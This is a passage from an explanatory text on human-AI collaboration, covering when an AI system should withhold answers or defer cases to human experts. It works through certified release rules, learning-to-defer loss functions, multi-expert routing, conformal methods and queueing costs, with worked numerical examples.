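If developers can describe a failure region, they can measure the AI's error rate there and use it as p, without relying on the confidence score to detect the region. In the 1,000-case example, that error rate is 0.45, above the threshold of 0.4, so the system withholds all 200 answers in the region whatever their stated confidence. The rule can be as simple as a brightness test that runs before the classifier.

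If some cases in the region are easier than others, the system can do better by withholding only the harder ones. Suppose a confidence score recalibrated on dark photographs alone splits the 200 cases in half, with error rates of 25% and 65%. Answering all of them costs 9,000 and withholding all of them costs 8,000, but answering the easier half and withholding the rest costs 2,500 + 4,000 = 6,500.

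Developers can search for such regions automatically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups a model's errors by concepts that people can name, and can divide a broad group, such as errors on blond men, into narrower ones, such as young men and men with rosy cheeks. People can also write the rules themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2022), people marked out the regions where a content-moderation model could be trusted, and the model acted only there. When the data change, this approach is safer than listing known failure regions, because the model makes no decision on a new kind of case until it matches one of the rules. With a list of failure regions, the model still decides cases in any failure region that hasn't been discovered.

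A rule for a region is only as reliable as the error rate measured there. Nine errors in 20 labelled cases also come to 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 68%. Even 90 errors in 200 leave a range of about 38% to 52%, which includes the threshold. Someone who only wants to minimise expected costs can still act on the best estimate, but an organisation that has promised a particular error rate needs stronger evidence.

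### Approving a release rule with expert checks

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how to gather that evidence for a generate-and-verify workflow, in which one language model writes an answer and a second scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model revises the answer and the second scores it again. A release rule sets a score threshold and a maximum number of rounds. The first answer to reach the threshold within that limit is released without human review. If none does, the task goes to a human expert. The workflow's coverage is the share of tasks released, and its selective risk is the error rate among released answers.

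Cho and Sun considered thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and limits of one to ten rounds, which makes 30 candidate rules. They wanted the rule that released the most answers while keeping errors among the released answers to 5% or less. A stricter rule isn't necessarily more accurate, so each rule needs its own evidence. Raising the threshold can change which version of an answer is released, and lowering the limit on rounds can cut off later answers that are more often right than the earlier ones.

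The method gathers evidence from pilot tasks. It gives each task one of the three thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes or ten rounds are over. An expert then marks any passing answer right or wrong. If an answer passes in round four, that check counts for every rule with the same threshold and a limit of four rounds or more. Tasks on which no answer passes need no check, but they still count towards the estimate of how often a rule releases an answer. The pilot ends after a fixed number of checks.

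Next, an exact binomial test calculates how likely each rule would be to do at least as well as it did if its true error rate were 5%. Suppose experts checked 100 answers that a rule would release and found one error. A rule with a 5% error rate would have at most one error in 100 answers 3.7% of the time. It would have at most two errors in 200 answers only 0.23% of the time, although the observed error rate is 1% in both cases. The test is called "exact" because it calculates these probabilities directly, so it remains valid for small numbers.

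Testing 30 rules raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Cho and Sun allow a 10% chance of approving any unsafe rule, and divide this allowance among the rules before the pilot starts. Each of the three rules with a ten-round limit gets 1.1%, and each of the other 27 gets 0.25%. The procedure, a weighted version of Holm's correction, begins with the rule whose p-value is smallest relative to its allowance. If that rule passes, the remaining rules share its allowance and the procedure moves to the next. It stops at the first failure. A ten-round rule with two errors in 200 would be approved, but one with a single error in 100 would not be unless other rules had already passed.

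Among the approved rules, the method picks the one with the highest estimated release rate. If no rule passes, experts handle every task.

Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, many of which required finding figures in several tables and calculating with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and the stronger GPT-6 Luna scored them. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 88.65% in the tenth, so a system that released every final answer would still have been wrong more than 11% of the time. The researchers set aside 1,000 questions for testing and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of checks. The selected rules released an average of 2.50% of answers with 1,000 checks and 24.17% with 5,000. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well below the 5% tolerance.

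These averages combine repetitions with different outcomes. After 1,000 checks, 27 of the 30 repetitions approved nothing, and three approved the rule that requires a perfect score within ten rounds, which released 25% of the test answers. After 5,000 checks, 29 repetitions selected that rule. The workflow had not improved, but the additional checks provided enough evidence to approve it. This took so many checks partly because answers pass the two lower thresholds far more often, so most checks concerned rules that were not safe enough to approve. The published release rates imply that, on average, at most about 130 of the first 1,000 checks were relevant to the rule that most repetitions eventually selected.

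Cho and Sun got worse results when they skipped the expert checks and released an answer once the verifier had scored it highly for three or five rounds in a row. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this rule released 77% to 87% of answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of them were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row met the tolerance but released only 1.3% of answers.

Approving a rule takes many more checks when its error rate is only slightly below the tolerance. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, Cho and Sun needed 600 checks when the margin was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one. They also proved that no method can avoid this steep growth, however many extra times it runs the AI. On 1,676 harder financial questions, 800 checks were too few to approve any rule at a 5% tolerance, even though the best candidate erred on only 1.48% of the answers it released. At a 10% tolerance,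 the method released an average of 10.6% of answers.

Gogulapati certified thresholds for the photograph classifier in a similar way and needed far less data. With a 5% target, a certified threshold gave 71% coverage using 250 labelled photographs and 85% using 1,000. Confidence ranked the photographs well, and every labelled photograph provided evidence about every threshold that accepted it.

For the financial questions, 5,000 checks are a lot of expert work. If checking an answer takes an expert as long as producing one, a rule that releases a quarter of answers saves that much work only after 20,000 further tasks. The checks add less work if the experts would have had to handle the pilot tasks anyway.

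### What the guarantee does not cover

Calibration has up to a 10% chance of picking a rule with an error rate above 5%, so the guarantee can fail. The guarantee also assumes that the experts' judgements are correct. In the financial study, no experts marked answers during a live pilot. The labels came from the benchmark's reference answers, which Cho and Sun corrected with AI help and their own review of ambiguous cases. That review changed the grades of more than half of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right, so the results depend a good deal on the grading.

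The guarantee applies only while the models stay fixed and new tasks resemble the pilot tasks. It no longer holds if a supplier updates either model or customers start asking about another kind of report. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests language models on shifted data with thresholds certified by a related method. One version exceeded its 5% error target in 6 of 27 tests.

The 5% limit is an average over all released answers. It permits 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and all 50 could fall in one group of 100 questions, making half the answers in that group wrong. An organisation that suspects such a failure region can test it separately, but it needs enough pilot tasks from that region. Even with a single candidate rule and the same 10% allowance, approval at the 5% limit requires at least 45 checked answers from the region, all correct.

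## How a system learns who should take each case

Chow's rule determines whether an AI should answer a case, but not who should take the case otherwise or whether that person would do better. A router has to compare decision-makers, so it needs an estimate of how often the model, the frontline user and the specialist are each right on similar cases.

### The deferral rule

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, and let cₖ be the cost of consulting decision-maker k on the same scale. For a case with recorded features x, the best choice is the decision-maker with the highest value of

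P(k is right | x) − cₖ

unless withholding an answer is worth more. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved the version with one person and no consultation cost. The system should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

Suppose sending a case to the model or the nurse adds no penalty, sending it to the specialist adds a penalty of 0.2, and withholding an answer is worth 0.55. If an error has a penalty of 100, as in the 1,000-case example, the penalty is 20 for using the specialist and 45 for withholding. The table applies the rule to four invented photographs.

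| Photograph | Model right | Nurse right | Specialist right | Specialist after her fee | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Model |
| Blurred, but the nurse has examined the patient | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Nurse |
| Dark | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Specialist |
| Clouded by a cataract | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Withhold |

The specialist is the most accurate on all four. Without a fee, the rule would send her everything, however little time she had.

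A rule that uses only the model's confidence has to treat the blurred and dark photographs alike, because the model is 55% confident on both. If the four kinds are equally common, the deferral rule earns an average of 0.725 per case. Handing over every case below 60% confidence earns 0.675, whether they all go to the nurse or all go to the specialist. Withholding an answer on all of these cases earns 0.638, barely more than the 0.625 the model earns by answering everything.

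Low confidence can also be the wrong reason to hand over a case. In the earlier melanoma example, the doctor was even less accurate than the model. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that it can be better to give such a person other cases, on which the model is more certain but the person is more accurate.

When somebody has already described a region where the model fails, a fixed rule like the brightness test can assign those cases without machine learning. The rule should be based on how accurate the model, the nurse and the specialist each are in that region. Machine learning becomes useful when nobody has described the regions, or when accuracy depends on many features at once.

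The probabilities in the rule depend on what information the router has. If it has only the photograph, it estimates the nurse's accuracy as her average on photographs that look similar. It could identify the blurred photograph as one she should take only if the record showed that she had examined the patient.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to the information the chosen person receives. Its system compares every pairing of an expert with a source of information, each with its own penalty. Suppose fetching a patient's earlier photographs carries a penalty of 0.05 and raises the nurse's accuracy on dark photographs from 0.55 to 0.80, but doesn't help the specialist. The nurse now scores 0.75 against the specialist's 0.70, so the case should stay with her.

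The rule minimises the total loss from errors, regardless of who bears it. Mozannar and Sontag examined this using 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated person. When a system deferred by comparing the estimated confidence of the two, the gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's.

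### A loss function that includes the person

To train a neural network, a program repeatedly works out how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work if the loss is the number of errors the whole system makes. That number jumps when a decision flips, but a slight change usually leaves every decision as it was, so the number stays the same and gives the program no direction in which to move the parameters.

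Researchers train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the count of errors. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the count, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule.

Mozannar and Sontag built their surrogate by adding one more output, "defer", to the classifier's list of labels. The network scores every label and the defer output, and a standard formula (softmax) converts the scores into shares q that add up to 1. For a training case with right label y and human answer m, the loss is

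L = −log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer)

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, only the first term remains. This is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the right label's share grows. When the person was right, the loss also falls as the share for "defer" grows. The system then takes whichever output has the largest share.

To prove that this is consistent, let a be the probability that the person is right. With unlimited data, each label's share becomes its probability divided by 1 + a, and the share for "defer" becomes a divided by 1 + a. Because everything is divided by the same number, comparing the shares gives the same decision as the deferral rule. For the blurred photograph, suppose the probability of disease is 0.55, the probability of no disease is 0.45, and the nurse is right with probability 0.75. The shares are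 then 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43, so the system defers.

A simpler method is to train a classifier without regard to the person, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the classifier's probability of being right with the person's. This method is also correct with unlimited data and flexible models. Mozannar and Sontag object that real models have limited capacity, so a classifier that ignores the person may waste it on cases the person handles well.

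They illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. The person classifies every case in the larger group correctly, but no straight boundary can. A classifier trained on all the cases does poorly on both groups. The system would do better if the classifier fit only the smaller group and the router sent the larger group to the person.

In 200 simulations of this kind, their method beat the simpler method of comparing probabilities by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The gain came from a variant of the loss that stops training the classifier on cases the person gets right. The loss as written above only matched the simpler method, because it still trained the classifier to fit every case. The amount of training data also mattered. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they simulated a person who knew five classes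 perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training photographs, their system was right on 70.1% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method. With the full training set, the average advantage across simulated people of different abilities was about one percentage point.

### Why joint training is hard

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that no efficient method can be relied on to find a good classifier and router together. They took the simplest version, in which the classifier and the router each draw one straight boundary and some pair of boundaries makes no errors at all. Without deferral, finding an errorless boundary is easy. With deferral, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair that beats a coin toss by any fixed margin, however small. (The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems, NP and RP, are different, as most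 computer scientists believe.)

In the proof, the person answers "no" to every case. The system can then answer "yes" only when a case falls on the model's side of the router's boundary and on the "yes" side of the classifier's. Finding the right router and classifier therefore means finding two lines that together separate the "yes" cases from the rest, which earlier researchers had shown to be hard.

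This is a worst case, and the problem may be easier on ordinary data. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote an exact search, which commercial optimisation software can run on problems of moderate size. Users can add conditions to the search, such as a limit on the share of cases deferred or equal error rates for different groups. In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible pair had an error rate of 7.5%. The exact search had an error rate of 11.2% on new cases, compared with 21.4% for training with Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the best of the older methods.

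For larger problems, they proposed a new surrogate:

L = −2 log( q(y) + [m = y] · q(defer) )

Unlike the 2020 loss, the new loss adds the two shares before taking the logarithm. When the person is right, a large share for either the right label or "defer" makes the loss small, so the classifier can ignore cases that the router will hand over. With the new loss, the error rate in the same simulation was 17.8%. However, reducing this loss in small steps can end in a solution that isn't the best one.

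Mozannar and colleagues could prove that their 2023 loss finds an errorless pair when one exists within the chosen type of model, but not that it is consistent in the general sense. The 2020 loss is consistent in that sense but is not guaranteed to find an errorless pair. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) introduced a family of losses with both guarantees. These differences seem to matter less in practice than the theory suggests. On real data, including chest X-rays and hate speech, the 2023 loss performed about as well as the best older method for each task.

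### Training in one stage or two

All these losses train the classifier and router together, in one stage. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) defines two-stage training as first training a predictor and freezing it, then training a router that treats the frozen predictor as one more expert.

One-stage training lets the classifier specialise in cases that people get wrong. Leitão and colleagues point out that the classifier may then be useless on the cases it hands over, so its output can't help the person who receives them. This is a problem in fraud detection, where analysts use the model's score as one piece of evidence when they review a purchase. Specialisation also makes the system brittle, because if the analysts become unavailable, the classifier has to take over cases it never learned to handle.

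Both problems would affect the nurse with the dark photograph. If a one-stage system has learned to send dark photographs to a specialist, it may grade them less accurately than an ordinary classifier would. When the specialist is away, the nurse may be better off with the older, less specialised system. Mozannar and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a term to the loss that makes the classifier fit every case to some degree.

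Two-stage training, in which the router is trained after the models are finished, is often the only option. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, note that retraining large language models along with a router can be too expensive, and that outsiders may get only the finished model because its training data are private. But when one expert is the best choice for most cases, a router trained this way can learn to send nearly everything to that expert and overlook specialists who are better on a small share. This is a serious fault in a router meant to handle a failure region, which is usually a small share of cases. Cortes and colleagues correct it by giving each expert a separate margin, which is the lead in score required during training before a case counts as safely assigned.

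### Several experts

Adding experts can make the model's own predictions worse, even though the router can ignore any expert who isn't useful. Liu and colleagues traced this to the loss function. The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's method gives each expert a "defer" output and adds a term to the loss for each expert who was right. With unlimited data, each label's share of the model's output is its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies.

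Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.7 and the other label 0.3. Their shares are 0.39 and 0.17 with one expert who is right 80% of the time, and 0.08 and 0.03 with ten such experts. The order is unchanged, so the loss is still consistent, but the network has to learn a much smaller difference from the same data.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". For each training case, it considers only the experts who were right and adds a term for the one with the highest current score. The divisor then never exceeds 2, however many experts there are. The researchers tested PiCCE on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts who each specialised in some dog breeds.

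| Number of experts | Error rate with the usual loss | Error rate with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 12 | 46.4% | 41.5% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |

They also used two sets of images with answers from real annotators. With the usual loss, going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% on the first set and from 1.3% to 3.4% on the second. With PiCCE, the error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4% on the first set. It still rose on the second, but by less, from 1.2% to 2.0%.

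Montreuil and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found a side effect of PiCCE. Its outputs add up to 1, so raising one expert's output lowers the others'. When two experts are both correct, training raises the output of the one with the higher score and lowers the other's. A small lead at the start of training can then become permanent. In a simulation built to expose this, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on cases where the specialist and other experts were all correct.

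Their alternative separates the two questions. One part of the network, the classifier head, estimates the probability of each label. Each expert also gets a separate head that estimates how likely that expert is to be right, with no requirement that the estimates add up to anything. The loss is

L = −log p(y) − (λ/J) Σⱼ [ tⱼ log uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − uⱼ) ]

where p(y) is the estimated probability of the right label, uⱼ is the estimated probability that expert j is right, tⱼ is 1 if expert j was right and 0 if not, J is the number of experts, and λ sets how much weight the experts get in total. Every expert who was right now gets a higher estimate, whatever the others did. To route a case, the system compares the largest label probability with the largest uⱼ, which is the deferral rule applied directly. Montreuil and colleagues also proved a limit on how many avoidable errors an imperfectly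 trained system can make. The limit doesn't loosen as experts are added, provided the weight per expert stays the same.

On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, separate heads reached 91.9% accuracy. A classifier that never deferred reached 90.8%, higher than PiCCE's 85.9%. Separate heads were the only method that beat the classifier alone with 8, 16 and 32 experts.

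Deferring still improved the result by only about one percentage point. Another test involved predicting forest types from map data, with five other models as experts. The system was right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary classifier. The system's classifier head alone scored 94.1%. If those figures cover the same cases, the system would have done better by never deferring.

The PiCCE and separate-heads papers each report that their own method performed best, but they tested it on different kinds of experts. Most of Liu and colleagues' simulated experts had distinct specialities, while duplicate experts are a harder test for PiCCE. A hospital's ophthalmologists probably fall in between, since they share most of their training but differ in a few specialities.

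Using separate heads is close to the simple method of training a classifier and comparing it with predictions about the person. The classifier's part of the loss doesn't involve the experts, so training doesn't focus the classifier on the cases they get wrong. This loses the advantage that Mozannar and Sontag demonstrated for limited models, but it lets the classifier still advise on cases it hands over.

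### Routing without training

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) route cases without training the router. They start from conformal prediction, a technique that turns a model's scores into a set of labels likely to include the right one. Developers choose a probability, such as 95%, and run the model on labelled cases it hasn't trained on. They then set a cut-off that the scores of about 95% of the right labels pass. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score passes the cut-off.

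If only one label remains, the system gives it as the answer. If several remain, it passes the case to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. To measure this, it calculates each expert's accuracy on past cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer were among the remaining labels.

Suppose a photograph of a skin lesion could show either a melanoma or a harmless mole. One dermatologist is right on 80% of all lesions, but on only 75% of 40 past cases where the choice was between these two. Another is right on 65% of all lesions, but on 90% of 40 such cases. The method sends the photograph to the second dermatologist. When many diagnoses are still possible, it tends to choose a dermatologist with good overall accuracy.

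Bary and colleagues compared this with trained routers on two collections of images.

| | Ten classes of everyday photographs | Seven kinds of skin lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, conformal method | 99.2–99.5% | 89.6–90.8% |
| Accuracy, best trained router | 99.6% | 89.2–90.2% |
| Answers needed from each expert, conformal method | 1,500 | 840 |
| Answers needed from each expert, trained routers | 50,000 | 8,000 |
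| Share of cases handed over, conformal method | 49–64% | 32–39% |
| Share of cases handed over, best trained router | 100% | 7–15% |

The ranges cover three underlying image models. On the everyday photographs, the trained routers had a small lead because they sent every picture to a person. On the skin lesions, where the experts were simulated, the conformal method matched the best trained router but sent at least twice as many cases to the experts. Training had also improved that router's own classifier, so fewer cases needed an expert.

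The trained routers fell behind the conformal method when they had fewer answers to learn from. Bary and colleagues estimate that the best of them needs between 11,000 and 26,000 answers per expert to be reliably more accurate than the conformal method is with 1,500.

The method assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases with the same right answer, which is untrue for many failure regions. Dark photographs, for example, can show any grade of disease, so a record of how well a nurse separates "mild" from "moderate" combines her results on dark and clear photographs. A trained router could learn that she struggles with the dark ones.

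The method also hands over every case where several labels remain, without checking that the chosen expert is more accurate than the model. In that respect it resembles deferral on low confidence, except that it chooses the recipient better.

### The data a router needs

To learn who should take a case, a router needs past cases that record the input, each possible decision-maker's answer, and the right answer. The right answer has to come from a source other than the person being assessed. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays where three or more radiologists agree on the right label and a different radiologist supplies the human decision.

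Ordinary work rarely produces such records. In the fraud detection systems that Leitão and colleagues describe, analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones on which the model is least confident, so nobody knows what they would have decided about the rest. With several analysts, the usual methods require all of them to judge the same purchases, and a team of ten would then review a tenth as many as if they divided the purchases among themselves.

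One way to handle missing human answers is to fill the gaps with predictions. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether a person would be wrong, used it to fill in the missing records, and then trained the router on everything. Yes/no predictions are enough because the loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer the person gave. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of cases, compared with an average of 95.2% for the simulated person alone and 95.1% for a method that compared confidences.

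Those 5,000 photographs were a random sample. Leitão and colleagues warn that filling in fails when people have seen only selected cases, as happens when a deferral system is already running. A clinic that has always sent dark photographs to a specialist has no record of how well nurses do on them, so a router trained on its files has to extrapolate for the photographs where its choice matters most.

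A clinic can avoid this by sending people a small random share of the cases they wouldn't normally get. In the 1,000-case example, escalating an ordinary case costs 23 instead of 5, so sending the specialist a random 40 of the 800 ordinary cases would cost an extra 720. That is more than a third of the 2,000 that escalation saves. The same sum would pay for a one-off study, but its results would go out of date.

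Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. When an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. The records then show how often analysts let fraud through but not how often they turned away honest customers, so a router can't distinguish a careful analyst from one who refuses too much. In eye screening, the same problem arises when nobody refers a patient who has a disease and it goes undiscovered until later.

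If experts will answer questions about old cases, developers can choose which questions to ask. Standard training asks every expert about every case. DeSalvo and colleagues instead pick one expert at random for each training case and ask that expert with a calculated probability. The probability is high when the routers that still fit the data disagree about that expert, and low when another answer would change little. An answer they had only a one-in-ten chance of requesting counts ten times in training, which keeps the estimates right on average. With ten experts and 10,000 cases, standard training needs 100,000 answers, while this method needs at most 10,000. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual questions.

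Information about the cases can be missing too. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues study how to choose what an expert sees. They need to estimate how often a nurse errs when she has a patient's earlier photographs, although only some training records include them. They make separate estimates for the cases she gets right without the photographs and the cases she gets wrong. Suppose she errs on 20% of cases without the photographs. With them, she errs on 10% of the cases she would otherwise get right and 60% of those she would otherwise get wrong. Her overall error rate with them is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, so fetching them doesn't reduce her errors. Every record helps to estimate the 20%, including those without earlier photographs. But the method needs each expert's unaided answer on every record, which is easier to get from a computer model than from a busy nurse.

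Experts also leave, join and change. Most trained routers can assign cases only to the experts whose answers they learned from, so adding a specialist requires collecting her answers and retraining the router. Bary and colleagues' conformal method needs only a record of a new expert's past answers, and it can immediately drop an expert who leaves. They also describe trained routers that can assess an unfamiliar expert from a small set of sample answers.

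Experts who stay can still change how they make decisions. Leitão and colleagues point out that analysts learn and revise their beliefs, and that fraudsters change tactics in response to the system. People may also decide differently when they know an AI has passed them the case, so records of their unaided work are an imperfect guide to how well they will handle those cases.

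## What handing cases on costs, and what happens when experts are busy

The specialist in the 1,000-case example charges a flat 20 per case and always has time. Both assumptions can make escalation look like less of a burden than it is. Her fee is only part of that burden, and most of the rest falls on people who have no say in how often a system hands cases on.

| Cost | Who bears it | Example |
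|---|---|---|
| Expert time | The organisation, and people whose cases the expert could have taken instead | An analyst reviews one purchase and leaves another to the model |
| Delay | The person the case concerns, and the frontline user who has to act in the meantime | A patient waits two weeks for a specialist's reading |
| Extra time and travel | The person the case concerns | A patient misses a day's work to visit another clinic |
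| Cases nobody decides | The person the case concerns | A patient never goes to the second appointment |
| A stream of hard or lopsided cases | The experts, and people whose cases they misjudge | A reviewer sees mostly one kind of case and begins to doubt correct answers |

A few undecided cases can remove most of the benefit of escalation. In the failure region of the example, escalating a case costs 35 and accepting the AI's answer costs 45. If one in ten escalated cases goes undecided, and an undecided case does as much harm as an error (100), the average cost of escalating rises to 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 100 = 41.5, and the saving falls from 10 to 3.5.

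The last problem in the table is that deferral can change the mix of cases the expert sees. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the systems answered 90% of cases, they handed over 38% to 48% of the rarer class. If new images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would make up 12% to 16% of the cases the expert sees.

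The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images, handed over by a deferral system, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people saw an even mix, and others saw mostly one class. The second group was less accurate on the class they saw most, whichever it was. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, as students do in multiple-choice exams. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis. If it is right, telling experts what mix to expect might help. Either way, the result undermines the assumption, built into most routers, that an expert's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases she receives.

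### Choosing cases when expert time is limited

If the specialist lacks the time to take every case where her advantage over the model exceeds her fee, the router has to rank those cases. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved which ranking is best when people can take at most a fixed share of cases. The best policy ranks cases by the model's expected loss minus the person's and hands over those where this difference is above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest value, zero or more, that keeps the share of cases handed over within the limit.

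Suppose the 200 cases in the failure region are 100 dark photographs and 100 photographs clouded by cataracts. The following error rates average to the 45% and 15% in the original example.

| Photographs | AI errs | Specialist errs | Errors avoided per 100 cases | Saving per 100 cases after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouded by cataracts | 50% | 25% | 25 | 500 |
| Dark | 40% | 5% | 35 | 1,500 |
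| Ordinary | 5% | 3% | 2 | −1,800 |

If the specialist has time for 100 cases, a router that picks those where the AI is least confident sends her the cataract cases and saves 500. Picking the cases where she improves most on the AI would instead send her the dark photographs and save 1,500. A random 100 cases from the region would save about 1,000, so ranking by the AI's confidence is worse here than choosing at random.

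By the same calculation, once the expert has taken on the dark photographs, each further case is worth 5 more than her usual fee, so the clinic could pay up to 25 per case for extra hours.

Okati and colleagues also tested a mismatch between the model and the triage policy, using 72 artificial data points and a model too simple to fit them all. The average squared error was 0.0053 when the model handled every point, and 0.0020 when the same model, without retraining, passed some points to a simulated person. Retraining the model to concentrate on the points it would keep reduced the error to 0.0009. But when they paired the retrained model with the earlier policy, the error rose to 0.0031, higher than the original model's 0.0020 with that policy. Leitão and colleagues warn that specialised models are brittle in this way.

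In practice nobody knows whether the model or the person will be right on a new case, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which cases to hand over. On tweets and galaxy images, the combined system made fewer errors than four alternatives at every limit they tried.

Assigning cases within a team is also harder because each member has a separate limit on how many they can take. Suppose analyst A judges one purchase correctly with probability 95% and another with probability 90%, while analyst B's figures are 90% and 60%. A is the better choice for both, but suppose each analyst can take only one. If A takes the first, which she is more likely to get right, the team makes 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions on average, compared with 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 if she takes the second. Leitão and colleagues therefore argue that a team should keep its best analyst for the cases where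 the others are most likely to err.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system for fraud review that makes this kind of assignment. One model estimates the probability that a purchase is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the purchase correctly, and can learn from records in which only one analyst reviewed each purchase. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of purchases at once, minimising expected cost while keeping everyone within their workload limit.

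Setting a fixed penalty for sending cases to each analyst would also limit their workload, but Alves and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't adjust to days off and changing shifts. Their system takes each day's workload limits as input, so it doesn't need retraining when staffing changes. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. They simulated the analysts because few public datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases.

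*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) addresses fraudsters' changing tactics by estimating how unfamiliar the current cases are and switching to a different deferral policy when they are too unfamiliar for the models to handle reliably. It reports better results than existing methods in fraud detection under capacity limits.

### How waiting times grow

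A limit on the number of cases doesn't show how long people will wait. If experts can clear 10 cases an hour and 8 arrive an hour on average, some people will still wait, because cases arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. Experts who are idle during a lull can't use that time later, when cases pile up.

The simplest queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. All of them join one queue. The experts work like a single reviewer who takes six minutes on average, with review times that vary at random (following an exponential distribution). If μ is the number of cases the experts can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

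1 / (μ − λ) hours

The last column of the table is μ / (μ − λ)², the total time one more case adds for everyone in the queue.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time experts are busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review | Total hours added by one more case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 | 10 |
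| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 | 40 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour adds less than a fifth to the workload but makes everyone's wait four times as long. At 9.5 cases an hour, an additional case spends two hours in the system and adds 38 hours to the total time other cases spend there. A fixed fee per case doesn't account for those 38 hours.

Suppose each hour that a case waits or is under review counts as a loss of 1 unit. Escalating a case from the failure region prevents a loss of 10 units, before counting delay. At 9 arrivals an hour, one more case adds 10 units of loss from delay, so the clinic should escalate no more than 9 cases an hour and accept the AI's answers on the rest. Its experts could handle a tenth case each hour, but keeping them busy all the time would make the queue grow without limit.

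Harder cases may also take longer to review. If a router sends experts only difficult cases and this slows them from 10 cases an hour to 9, the average time to a decision doubles from 30 minutes to an hour when 8 cases arrive per hour.

### Deferring to experts who are already busy

The table gives long-run averages, but a router often has access to the current queue length. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the best policy for a language model whose uncertain answers go to a queue of experts. The policy defers an answer when the expected cost of an error is greater than the expert's fee plus the cost of the delay that the new case would cause. This delay grows with the queue, so when more cases are waiting, an answer must be less reliable to be worth deferring.

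In the paper's main experiments, an error cost 1, an expert review 0.25, and each case in the queue 0.03 per round. One question arrived each round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in that round. With these figures, the best policy never defers an answer that is at least 70% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. The queue holds eight cases, and the policy can't defer anything when it is full.

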